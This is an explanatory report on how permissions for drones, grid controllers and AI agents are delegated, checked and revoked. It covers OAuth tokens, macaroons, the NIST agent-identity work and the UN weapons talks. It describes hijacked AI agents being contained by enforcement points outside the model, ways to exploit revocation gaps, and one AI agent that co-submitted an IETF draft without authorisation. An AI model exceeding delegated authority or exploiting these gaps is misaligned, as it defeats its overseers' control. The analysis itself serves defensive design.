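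An aircraft may need several monitors, and these can trigger conflicting actions. F3269 grew out of NASA research on small drones, which combined monitors for avoiding the ground, staying within a permitted area and making a forced landing. The researchers had to decide when safety should take priority over the mission, and when protecting people should take priority over saving the aircraft. For example, a drone about to leave its permitted area might be able to stay inside only by landing on a road.

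The same architecture could enforce permissions. A monitor on the patrol drone could store the captain's conditions and block the weapon whenever one of them failed, regardless of the targeting software's output. But run-time assurance checks safety, and a drone can fly safely and aim accurately after its permission has ended. The monitor would detect this only if it received the permission state as well as the altitude. Switching back is also harder, because an instrument can confirm that an aircraft has cleared a hill but not that the captain's order still stands.

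### What a weapon or a power grid lacks

These systems work partly because their designers can rely on favourable conditions. Engineers survey a railway before trains run on it. Regulation 157 limits lane keeping to particular kinds of road. Trains and cars can usually stop, and aircraft can usually climb or land. The people running a railway's radio network want the messages to get through. A car or an aircraft monitor needs no radio because its backup is on board.

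| System | Known surroundings | Safe fallback | Cooperative communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train under ETCS | Yes, the track and its speed limits | Stop, though a burning train should leave a tunnel first | Usually |
| Car with lane keeping | Mostly, on approved kinds of road | Stop, with some risk from traffic behind | Not needed; the driver is in the car |
| Aircraft with run-time assurance | Depends on the monitor | A recovery manoeuvre that engineers have checked | Not needed for the switch |
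| Patrol drone | The map, but not who is in the valley | Hold fire, unless friendly troops depend on it | No, the enemy may jam or imitate them |
| Breaker controller | The network, but not every fault | Depends on the fault and the load | Usually, but not during a cyberattack |

A safe fallback limits the harm that jamming can do to a railway. An attacker who jams the radio can delay trains, or stop them on lines where they brake when contact is lost, but cannot make a train run past the end of its authority. Jamming the patrol drone's link can stop it firing, which may be exactly what the enemy wants. Designers then face pressure to let the weapon keep its permission to fire without a link, and each exception weakens the rule that permission ends when the link is lost.

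Power grid operators know their network well and usually own or lease their communications, but they cannot safely stop the whole system the way a railway can usually stop a train. Opening a breaker can overload other lines, and leaving it closed can let a fault continue to cause damage. The engineer who authorises the controller therefore needs a fallback for each kind of fault, and perhaps for each level of load.

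## What do digital authorization standards contribute?

Office software has long had a way to delegate a right to act. When someone lets a calendar app read her email, the email provider gives the app a *token*, a short piece of data representing her permission. A token typically identifies who may use it, what it allows (its *scope*) and when it expires. The issuer signs it cryptographically, so anyone with the right key can confirm that nobody has altered it. An ETCS message also carries proof of its sender, but a token can support a chain of grants from one holder to the next.

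A signed token is useful to a drone because the drone can check it without a radio link. At 14:31 the patrol drone's enforcement point could still verify the signature on the captain's order and compare the order's end time with its own clock.

The simplest tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. An enemy who copied one from a captured drone could use it elsewhere. Other tokens work only if the holder also proves it has a particular secret key.

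### Three parties and one cancellation

OAuth is the family of token standards behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, maintains it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how software swaps one token for another.

The software sends an authorization server a token for the person it represents, and can add a token for the party that will act. The server then decides whether to issue a new token. That token can allow *impersonation*, where the holder becomes indistinguishable from the person, or *delegation*, where the token identifies both. Impersonation would damage the audit trail just as a drone logging in with the captain's credentials would.

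Suppose headquarters runs an authorization server, and each drone's enforcement point accepts its tokens. The details are invented.

| Time | What happens | Acting for the captain | Scope | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The server issues a token to the patrol drone | Patrol drone | Search, track, engage | 16:00 |
| 15:10 | The patrol drone asks the server for a token for the second drone | Second drone, with the patrol drone listed as an earlier actor | Track | 16:00 |
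| 15:20 | The captain cancels his order | Depends on the server | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |

The second drone's token lists earlier actors inside the entry for the current one, much as a forwarded email contains the messages before it. But Jones and colleagues forbid enforcement points from using earlier actors in access decisions. If headquarters learned that the enemy had captured the patrol drone at 15:05, finding that drone's name in the token would help an investigator, but an enforcement point could not refuse access on that basis alone.

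The captain can control the handover in advance through an optional token field that names who may act for the token's subject. The server could then refuse to issue a token to a drone not named there. The standard also lets the server issue a token with a narrower scope, but does not require this.

At 15:20 the captain wants both drones to stop. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) define a request for cancelling a token in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009). They designed it mainly for cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, so the request has to come from the software that holds the token. They acknowledge that the person who granted access may also cancel it, but they do not specify how.

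Even if the captain cancels the patrol drone's token at the server, the second drone's token may remain valid. The revocation standard leaves it to each server's policy whether related tokens are cancelled too. The exchange standard treats a swap as a one-time event that does not closely tie the new token to the old one, and whether a cancellation carries over depends on the implementation.

Even if the server cancels both tokens, the cancellation may not reach the second drone. An enforcement point that checks every token with the server will receive the cancellation, provided it has a link. One that checks only the token's signature will keep accepting the token unless the server contacts it some other way, and Lodderstedt and colleagues describe that contact as not yet standardised. The second drone could therefore follow the truck for another 40 minutes even if its builders followed both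 standards.

Their alternative is to issue leases, in the form of short-lived tokens that the software keeps renewing. With five-minute tokens, the second drone would stop by 15:25 even if the cancellation never reached it.

If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the revocation standard also requires the software to assume that the token still exists. A captain whose cancellation gets no answer should likewise assume that the drone's permission is still in force.

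### Narrowing a token without the server

At 15:10 the patrol drone needed to reach headquarters to get a token for the second drone. If its own token had been a *macaroon*, a type that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, it could have narrowed that token and passed on the narrowed version. Any holder of a macaroon can add conditions, called caveats, that no holder can remove.

This works through a chain of signatures. H is a function that mixes a key with some text. It is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

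- s₀ = H(K, token identifier)
- s₁ = H(s₀, "inside the valley, until 16:00")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "track only")

The issuer keeps the key K secret. The patrol drone holds a token with the signature s₁. It adds the restriction "track only", computes s₂, and gives the second drone the new token without s₁. The second drone cannot delete "track only", because it would need s₁ to produce a valid signature for the shorter list of restrictions. An enforcement point that knows K recomputes the chain and compares the result with the token's signature.

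An enforcement point that can check macaroons this way can also create them, so an enemy who extracted K from a captured drone could issue new permissions. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures instead, so its enforcement points need only a public key, which cannot be used to forge tokens.

Caveats automatically enforce most of the narrowing rule from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, under which a child grant may not exceed its parent in permissions, scope, budget or end time. If the captain's grant allows the set of actions P₀ and each caveat i allows only the set Cᵢ, the holder at the end of a chain of n caveats may take only the actions that the grant and every caveat allow, P₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ. This set cannot be larger than P₀. Permitted places narrow in the same way, and the end time is the earliest one in the chain.

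Budgets are harder to enforce. If a one-shot token is copied to two drones, each has a valid permission to fire. To prevent this, either both drones must be able to reach a shared counter, or the patrol drone must divide the budget beforehand and give one of them no shots.

The narrowing rule also limits each grant, but not what a holder can do by combining several. In its draft threat model, the Decentralized Identity Foundation accepts that a delegate may combine what it receives with permissions it already has, but warns that the combination can allow more than any of the grants was meant to. Suppose an artillery unit has already allowed the second drone to mark targets with a laser. Once the drone also has permission to follow the captain's truck, it could guide a shell onto the truck, although the captain allowed only tracking. The Foundation wants the combined authority to be evaluated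 at the moment of action. It doesn't recommend banning onward delegation, because people would then share credentials instead.

### Eight meanings of "revoke"

Cancelling an order can mean several things. In 2001, Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera classified revocations along three dimensions, which they called propagation, dominance and resilience. In the table, the captain revokes the patrol drone's permission to track. A lieutenant, using authority she got from the captain, had separately given the drone the same permission.

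| Dimension | What the captain must decide | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Does the second drone lose its permission too? | Local: no, only the patrol drone does | Global: yes, along with anyone further down the chain |
| Dominance | Does the lieutenant's grant to the patrol drone survive? | Weak: yes | Strong: no, because her authority came from the captain |
| Resilience | Can she simply grant the permission again at 15:30? | Deletion: yes | Negative permission: no, a standing prohibition overrides her new grant |

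Three dimensions with two options each give eight kinds of revocation. A separate grant from the colonel would survive even a strong revocation by deletion, because his authority does not come from the captain.

The captain needs different kinds of revocation at different times. If he calls off the mission, he wants a global, strong revocation that nobody below him can quietly reverse. If the patrol drone has a faulty camera, a local revocation is better, because the second drone should carry on. An OAuth revocation request can't express this choice, because besides the sender's credentials it contains only the token and an optional hint about the token's type.

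Lodderstedt and colleagues argue that servers can safely differ on whether cancelling one token also cancels related ones, because software must always be ready for a token to stop working. This is reasonable for a website, which can ask the user to log in again, but it is a poor rule for drones from two builders, since the captain would not know whether the second drone was still following the truck.

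The 2001 classification describes which permissions should remain after a revocation takes effect. None of its dimensions covers how long the revocation takes or how it applies to an action already under way.

### Announcing a change

A server can notify other systems of a change without waiting for them to ask whether a token is still valid. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises how one system sends signed notices to others. The companion Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines specific notices, such as that a user's session has ended or that a device no longer complies with security policy. If a laptop fails a security check, an email provider that receives the notice can cut off the laptop's access before its token expires.

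Headquarters could use the same method to tell every enforcement point that the captain's order had ended. The device notice is the nearest thing in these standards to a warning that a drone's navigation has degraded, though it is meant to report whether a device complies with an organisation's policy. The receiver decides how to respond, so two drones could respond differently to the same notice.

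The Decentralized Identity Foundation sees these notices as a likely way to report that a mission has ended or that a principal can no longer supervise it. It argues in its draft that a standard source for that information is missing.

### Valid when issued, wrong when used

The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that systems can act on delegated authority that is no longer valid, because they check permission when they issue a credential and may not check it again when they act. Programmers have long known the same bug in software that checks a condition and then acts on the old result after the condition has changed.

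Suppose friendly troops capture the truck at 14:25. The patrol drone's token is valid until 16:00, and nobody has revoked it, perhaps because nobody remembered that the drone had permission to fire. Every check still passes. The draft calls this "ghost execution".

Leases may not solve this, because software can renew a credential automatically after the mission has lost its purpose. The draft therefore separates the credential's lifetime from the mission's. JAUS has a similar weakness, because the captain's station keeps control by repeating its request. The repeated requests show that the station is running, but not that the captain still wants the truck destroyed.

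The draft would also require systems to check, at the moment of action, whether the person who issued a grant can still supervise it. It defines five states for that person, from normal to permanently incapacitated. If the captain were wounded at 14:20, his station might go on renewing the drone's permission. Under the draft, authority would pass to somebody named beforehand once he stopped responding.

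Armies already have rules of succession for people, and a drone could use similar ones. But the five states draw on the law of legal capacity and research on supported decision-making, and the draft's main examples concern ageing and illness. In the valley, silence is just as likely to mean jamming as incapacity. A drone that treated every silence as incapacity would let the enemy trigger a change of principal by jamming.

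The draft is an argument about design and reports no experiment. It also deliberately leaves out the reliability of the system that acts, including whether the patrol drone can determine its own position.

### Scoring the standards

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether existing standards could contain an AI agent whose model an attacker fully controls. It derives eight requirements and scores nine standards against them. Besides token exchange, macaroons and Biscuit, the nine are OAuth 2.1 (a planned update of OAuth), OpenID Connect (for logging in), SPIFFE (which gives each running program an identity), mutual TLS and DPoP (two ways to tie a token to a key), and the authorization part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools.

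| Requirement | Standards that fully meet it, in their judgment |
|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can only narrow | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token is useless elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Tokens are short-lived | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE |
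| Revocation promptly reaches enforcement points | None |
| A complete record that reveals tampering | None |
| Something outside the AI model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

The two researchers scored the specifications from their own reading and invite others to challenge the scores. Their scores for MCP are inconsistent. One table gives it partial credit for revocation and key changes and none for records, while another does the reverse.

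The score of "none" for revocation also needs a caveat, because the comparison does not include separate scores for the OAuth revocation standard or the Shared Signals Framework, the documents most directly concerned with revocation. The revocation standard would probably get only partial credit, because it leaves so much to each server, but including both would strengthen the comparison.

They then examined four products for connecting or building AI agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the first three met none of the eight requirements, and MCP partly met some. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not claim to be authorization systems, so developers have to add the missing controls.

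Dantuluri and Sundi also built an enforcement point of about 160 lines of code that combines several of the ideas. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so a check before every shot would barely delay a weapon if the weapon carried everything the check needed.

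The comparison with 8,100 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers gave the undefended agent permission for everything. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the code or tested it with a live AI model. Still, the basic result is plausible. A check outside the model limits a hijacked drone to the permissions it already has, but those permissions might still let it fire at the wrong truck inside the captain's box.

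None of the eight requirements covers the return of authority, loss of contact, or physical conditions such as a position error.

### Which of these are standards?

RFC 8693 and RFC 7009 are IETF standards at the Proposed Standard level. Most newer documents on AI agents have a lower status. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, but it has no official standing until a working group adopts it, and it expires after six months unless renewed. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a case in which an AI agent and a human co-wrote an IETF draft about gaps in delegated authority and submitted it without the working group's authorisation.

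| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, RFC 8693 | IETF standard | Swapping tokens and recording who acts for whom |
| Token revocation, RFC 7009 | IETF standard | Asking a server to cancel a token |
| OAuth 2.1 | Working-group draft | An update of the core OAuth rules |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Individual draft; the April version expired on 1 November | A consistent way to describe delegated actors |
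| Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft; the June version expires on 17 December | Rules for checking a chain of actors |
| NIST's ten tenets | Blog post | Design principles for agent identity |
| NIST's practice guide | Planned | Worked examples using existing standards |

Both individual drafts are attempts to repair token exchange. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications do not describe delegated actors consistently across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record the chain of actors, some of which show only part of the chain. With one of these partial records, an ally could accept a drone's token without seeing every unit that had handled the task.

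The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a concept paper on agent identity, NIST asked, among other things, how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports. The proposed project would demonstrate how to apply existing identity standards to agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this work is not binding, although NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers and supervisors expect.

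In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of NIST posts about agent identity. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns that people who receive too many approval requests start accepting them by reflex. One alternative it mentions is a "flight plan", in which a person approves the limits of an agent's actions beforehand, as the captain does in the 14:00 order.

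*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October with ten principles. They call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and a record that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by the practice guide. In September, NIST (2026) had already finalized related guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

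### What a drone or a substation still needs

A macaroon could carry the caveat "position error below 10 metres". But none of these standards defines how to measure the error or which sensor to trust, so two builders could interpret the same caveat differently. An enemy who feeds a drone false satellite signals may also make the error look small.

Caveats also create a problem when conditions improve. A revoked OAuth token cannot be restored, so its holder needs a new grant. This strict restoration rule would prevent a revoked permission from returning at 14:41. But an enforcement point rechecks a caveat each time the permission is used. If the captain had written "operator on the link" as a caveat, the drone's permission to engage would return as soon as the link did.

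If a drone may be disconnected for a long time, its designers must choose between short and long tokens. With five-minute tokens, the drone would lose every permission by 14:36, including permission to fly home unless they gave it a separate, longer token for the return. A two-hour token would let it keep flying, but the captain could not count on cancelling the token. Expiry also depends on a working clock. Many machines set their clocks from satellite navigation, so false signals might cause them to accept an expired token.

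The guidance on disconnection is also inconsistent. Bucci and Lu want systems to refuse unverified actions even during a network outage. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's threat model allows exceptions for safety-critical systems where refusing would do more harm than continuing, provided someone designs and justifies them. The breaker controller would need such an exception, but neither draft specifies a format for recording it.

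Some physical acts also cannot be undone. OAuth's revocation standard tolerates a short delay in which some servers know about a cancellation and others do not. An app that reads a calendar during that delay usually does little harm, but a drone could destroy a truck. OAuth lists "track" and "engage" as scopes without defining either, and leaves their meaning to the services that use them.

A programme could require a single-use token for every shot. Transaction tokens, which tie permission to one transaction instead of a whole session, might be a starting point. But if a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, the captain's permission can still end before it does, so the programme would also have to decide whether to check the permission again in flight, and where to send the missile if that permission has ended.

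## Why has no common specification emerged?

Published rules cover a train's permission to move, a car's handover to its driver and an app's access to a calendar. Different builders follow these rules, and testers can check compliance. Nothing comparable covers a drone's permission to fire or an adaptive controller's permission to open a breaker. Nobody appears to have studied why. Most available explanations address slightly different questions, such as why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons or why Pentagon policy is so vague, so applying them here takes some inference.

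Comparisons with railways and roads can test explanations for the lack of a common specification. An explanation that applies equally well to trains can't be the whole reason, because trains got a specification anyway.

### The right amount of control varies

The US government holds this view openly. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, paraphrases the US mission to the United Nations as saying in 2016 that its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term. Russia takes a similar position. In September 2026 its delegate wanted states to choose their own forms and methods of human control, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting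 Parties*).

There is good evidence that governments left the amount of control open on purpose. This explains why policies contain no numbers, but not why there is no shared format for stating them. European railways also disagree about how long a train may run without radio contact, yet they share a standard, ETCS, that lets each railway set its own limit.

Vague policy has caused confusion inside the Pentagon too. A former official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare describes the same mistake and explains that the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review. If the department's own staff could misread the policy that badly, a contractor is unlikely to work out from it what a drone should do when its link returns.

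### Nobody agrees what an autonomous weapon is

Tan argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and some official definitions have differed widely. In 2011 the British definition required a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction". The article *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence. The patrol drone, which matches trucks to a description, would not have met the British definition.

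In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for moving the boundary of the definition again, to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Under their definition, a program at headquarters that chose a truck as a target and sent a drone to attack it would need the same scrutiny as the drone.

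*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes less disagreement, treating the definitions used by the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch as versions of the predominant view.

The gap narrowed further on 4 September 2026, after Tan's article, when a UN expert group adopted a working characterisation by consensus. According to another automatic UN transcript, its chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The characterisation covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects belong to that class, as the captain's drone does. It does not cover a weapon that attacks only a group that people have themselves identified, such as a particular formation.

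The agreement settled nothing about the drone's permission at 14:41. Two of Tan's examples suggest a better definition wouldn't have helped much. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. The same aircraft counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its users permit, so the definition can't replace the permission.

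In Tan's other example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan treats whether the drones may hunt them one by one as a problem with the phrase "specific target group". The answer also depends on when the grant of authority lapses, which the brigade could state in its order without deciding whether the swarm is autonomous.

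Disputed definitions have taken up negotiators' time, but a specification could avoid the dispute by applying to any machine with a permission state. Railways never had to define an autonomous train, because ETCS applies to any train that carries the equipment. Cars have a widely used vocabulary, SAE International's six levels of driving automation, but the parts of UN Regulation 157 that a tester can check are its time limits and braking rates.

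Some proposed new terms would not help a tester either. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" human control is overly vague and contentious, and that "mindful" would be better.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

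The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to produce its report, which covers human judgment and control, risk reduction and accountability. Some delegations were unhappy about what had been cut. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph the day before adoption because some states would not accept the word "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria's delegate recalled that the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. It may have come from a sentence in the December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS, under which states "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

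The other gaps matter more to an engineer. A week later, at the United Nations preparatory meeting, France listed four subjects that the report lacked:

- legal reviews of modified systems
- limits on a system changing its own mission parameters
- the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations
- the practical side of accountability

Panama regretted the absence of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. A rule against a system changing its own mission parameters would stop it from widening its own permission. So negotiators came close to addressing this problem, but postponed it. The American delegate blamed lack of time for some of the gaps, while Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

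The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV, reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating new rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

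The difference in voting rules between weapons and cars helps to explain why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in October 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The UN's vehicle regulations also come from a body without a veto. Four-fifths of the countries voting can adopt a regulation, and a country that dislikes it need not apply it.

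A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have contained a specification, and engineers can write one without a treaty. Diplomats have already set a testable time limit on a weapon under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, using the same consensus rule that applies to its talks on autonomous weapons. The convention's 1996 protocol on mines requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that disables the rest, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Neither mechanism needs a radio. A mine's timer is much simpler than a drone's permissions, but the protocol shows that diplomats can agree on testable requirements when enough governments want them.

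### Secrecy

One possible explanation is secrecy, since armed forces classify many of their rules of engagement. An enemy who knew that a patrol drone lost its permission to fire after ten seconds without a link would know how long to jam it. An enemy who knew that it ignored vehicles near a hospital could protect his own by parking them there. The need for secrecy does distinguish weapons from trains, because a railway can publish its limit on radio silence and hardly anyone gains from knowing it.

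Secrecy explains why particular values would be withheld better than it explains why there is no shared format. Allied aircraft already identify themselves using a shared format and secret codes, and a permission could work the same way. The evidence that secrecy prevented a common standard is also indirect, and no official seems to have publicly given it as the reason. Nor can secrecy explain the lack of a standard for the electricity grid, where NERC publishes its deadlines for withdrawing access. A classified standard for weapons might even exist without outsiders being able to know.

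Concern about commercial secrets is better documented. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record in September that nothing in the expert report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A conformance test need not require sharing any of these. NATO's tests for drone control stations, for example, concern the messages that systems exchange.

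### Separate programmes and separate regulators

Bondar and Mande document this explanation well, at least for American command software. Each service is building its own: Next Generation Command and Control in the Army, Project Overmatch in the Navy, Project Dynamis in the Marine Corps and the Advanced Battle Management System in the Air Force. Drone makers add their own, such as Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND. In May 2026 the Army held an event at Fort Carson to get contractors' systems to communicate through open interfaces. CSIS calls this effort a patch on a fragmented architecture.

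Ukraine did better despite having a worse mixture of equipment. Its Delta software connects around 400 types of drone in one network. Delta started in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and grew as units asked for more. It now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps to identify friendly forces and carries live video. But as Bondar and Mande describe it, a commander still decides whether to attack in a typical strike, so Delta does not have to handle that permission.

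Infrastructure regulation is divided by sector. NERC and FERC cover the North American grid. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency oversees drinking water, and the Department of Transportation regulates pipeline safety. A water regulator cannot apply its rules for pumps to a substation.

Europe's railways were at least as fragmented. They had more than 20 national signalling systems, and the Thalys trains between Paris, Brussels, Cologne and Amsterdam had to carry equipment for as many as seven of them. This fragmentation led to the European Train Control System (ETCS), because trains had to cross borders and, from 1996, the EU passed laws requiring their equipment to work together.

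Another possible explanation, inferred from this, is that a standard appears when one organisation's machines have to process messages from another's. This fits the military cases too. NATO allies wanted to share drones, so STANAG 4586 defines how to hand over control of one. Armies buy robots and control stations from different companies, so JAUS defines which station controls a robot. In both cases, engineers standardised what had to pass between the two sides. But permission to fire has usually stayed inside the programme that built the weapon, and a breaker controller's permissions stay inside one utility.

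If so, demand for a common specification should grow. Bondar and Mande want an Army surveillance drone to be able to direct a Navy loitering munition that is closer to the target. Before firing, the munition would need to identify who had authorised it to fire, and the Army and Navy would have to agree on how to express that authorisation.

### Pressure for speed

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Bondar and Mande make the case at more length, arguing that radio jamming makes remotely piloted drones useless, that Russia is learning from each engagement in Ukraine, and that the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating".

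Urgency is not the main reason no common specification has emerged, though it may make developers unwilling to spend three years on a standards committee. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and STANAG 4586 and JAUS are older, so engineers had years to add permissions to those two standards before the war in Ukraine made the work more urgent. Competition between car makers also didn't stop governments from agreeing on Regulation 157.

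The need to move quickly can also be a reason to adopt a common format. *Defining Autonomy* argues that incompatible systems slow the American military down, and it mainly recommends a software layer that works with any manufacturer's drone. Time pressure probably better explains why the subject gets little attention now than why nobody wrote a specification earlier.

### Immature technology

One explanation is that it is too early to standardise. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that finds its own route, identifies its own target and chooses how to attack it. They say Russia's V2U has come closest, but later describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

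Target-recognition technology is changing, which limits what a specification could contain. The captain's condition that a vehicle must match a description would be hard to write so that two builders' software gave the same result for every truck. But the technology for checking an end time or blocking a release is old. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters by itself, dates from the early 1990s. ETCS supervised human drivers long before anyone combined it with automatic driving, and the ASTM standard for run-time assurance lets an aircraft carry software that nobody fully trusts, as long as a simpler system can overrule it.

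In 2012 the US Defense Science Board published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which advised the Pentagon to abandon its debate over "levels of autonomy", which rank machines from remote control to full independence. This advice can look like an argument against standardising autonomy at all. The board thought the levels focused too much on the computer and too little on how it and its operator share the work. For example, the patrol drone's permissions at 14:30 and 14:32 are quite different, so the captain would learn very little from a single fixed level assigned to the drone.

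The board rejected levels as a way of classifying machines. It proposed a framework in which designers explicitly assign each function to a person or a machine, and the assignment can vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command. It didn't specify how a machine should move from one assignment to another.

### The view that existing rules are enough

Commanders have granted, limited and withdrawn permission to use force for centuries without a machine-readable format. A captain can write "if the link drops, come home" in an order. Rules of engagement already establish who may approve what. American weapons programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard under which engineers list hazards and reduce them. A weapon that regains permission too early is the sort of hazard that belongs on that list. Testers can jam the link to see how the weapon responds, and senior officials then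 review the weapon.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the law already applies as well. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that his government saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. No well-known accident has involved a weapon firing because its permission was restored too soon. On this view, a standard would add paperwork and might build a poor solution into every weapon at once.

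Much of this is right, especially for a single programme whose builders, testers and users talk to each other. Outsiders can't show that its unpublished requirements are inadequate. The argument is weaker when equipment changes hands. A colonel who takes over a drone from another unit cannot read its hazard analysis during a mission, and will tend to assume it behaves like the last one they used.

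The effect of an order also depends on how software interprets it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement, but the computer's broad criteria had widened what those rules allowed. Better testing might have caught this, so the case supports stricter use of the existing rules as well as new ones. As for the lack of accidents, few weapons that choose their own targets have been widely used, and armed forces rarely publish near misses.

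The United States opposes binding rules, but in September its delegate asked for more work on "what specific measures states should implement" to comply with existing law. This suggests that orders and testing had not fully settled those measures.

### The view that a standard would legitimise weapons that should be banned

Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. In a working paper for the September talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the others to targets that are military by nature. Neither position is about technical standards, but both lead naturally to an objection to them.

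A patrol drone that targeted people could lose its permission when it should, wait for a captain to renew it, pass every conformance test, and then kill someone because his outline matched a description. If it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, better control over its permissions does not make it right. A certificate would also help the drone's sellers. Ministers could cite it in parliament, allies could connect the drone to their own networks, and debate would move from whether to use such weapons to which version of the standard they met. The manufacturers and ministries that wanted the weapon would probably have written much of that standard.

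The history of landmines gives this objection some support. The 1996 rules on self-destruction did not stop many countries from agreeing to ban anti-personnel mines the following year. Most countries have given up these mines, but the United States stayed out of the ban. In its 2004 and 2020 policies, it justified keeping mines that destroy or disable themselves by arguing that they posed less danger to civilians.

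Campaigners who dislike the certificate might still want the tests, because a ban on weapons that people cannot control needs some way to identify such weapons. A weapon that ignores a valid halt command in a test would be an easy case. But the objection still stands for weapons that target people. A standard could at most state that passing it is not a legal review and does not stop a treaty from banning the weapon. The objection hardly applies to breaker controllers, which would be one reason to begin with them.

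### Who could write one

Several bodies could write much of the specification under their existing powers, but none has binding rules that cover both weapons and the power grid.

| Body | What it could write | Who would have to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | An agreement on permission messages, alongside those for drone control | Allies that ratify and implement it |
| SAE International | A new JAUS service for permissions | Nobody, unless buyers put it in their contracts |
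| ISO and IEC, the international bodies for general and electrical standards | Common terms and test methods; IEC already writes standards for substations | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
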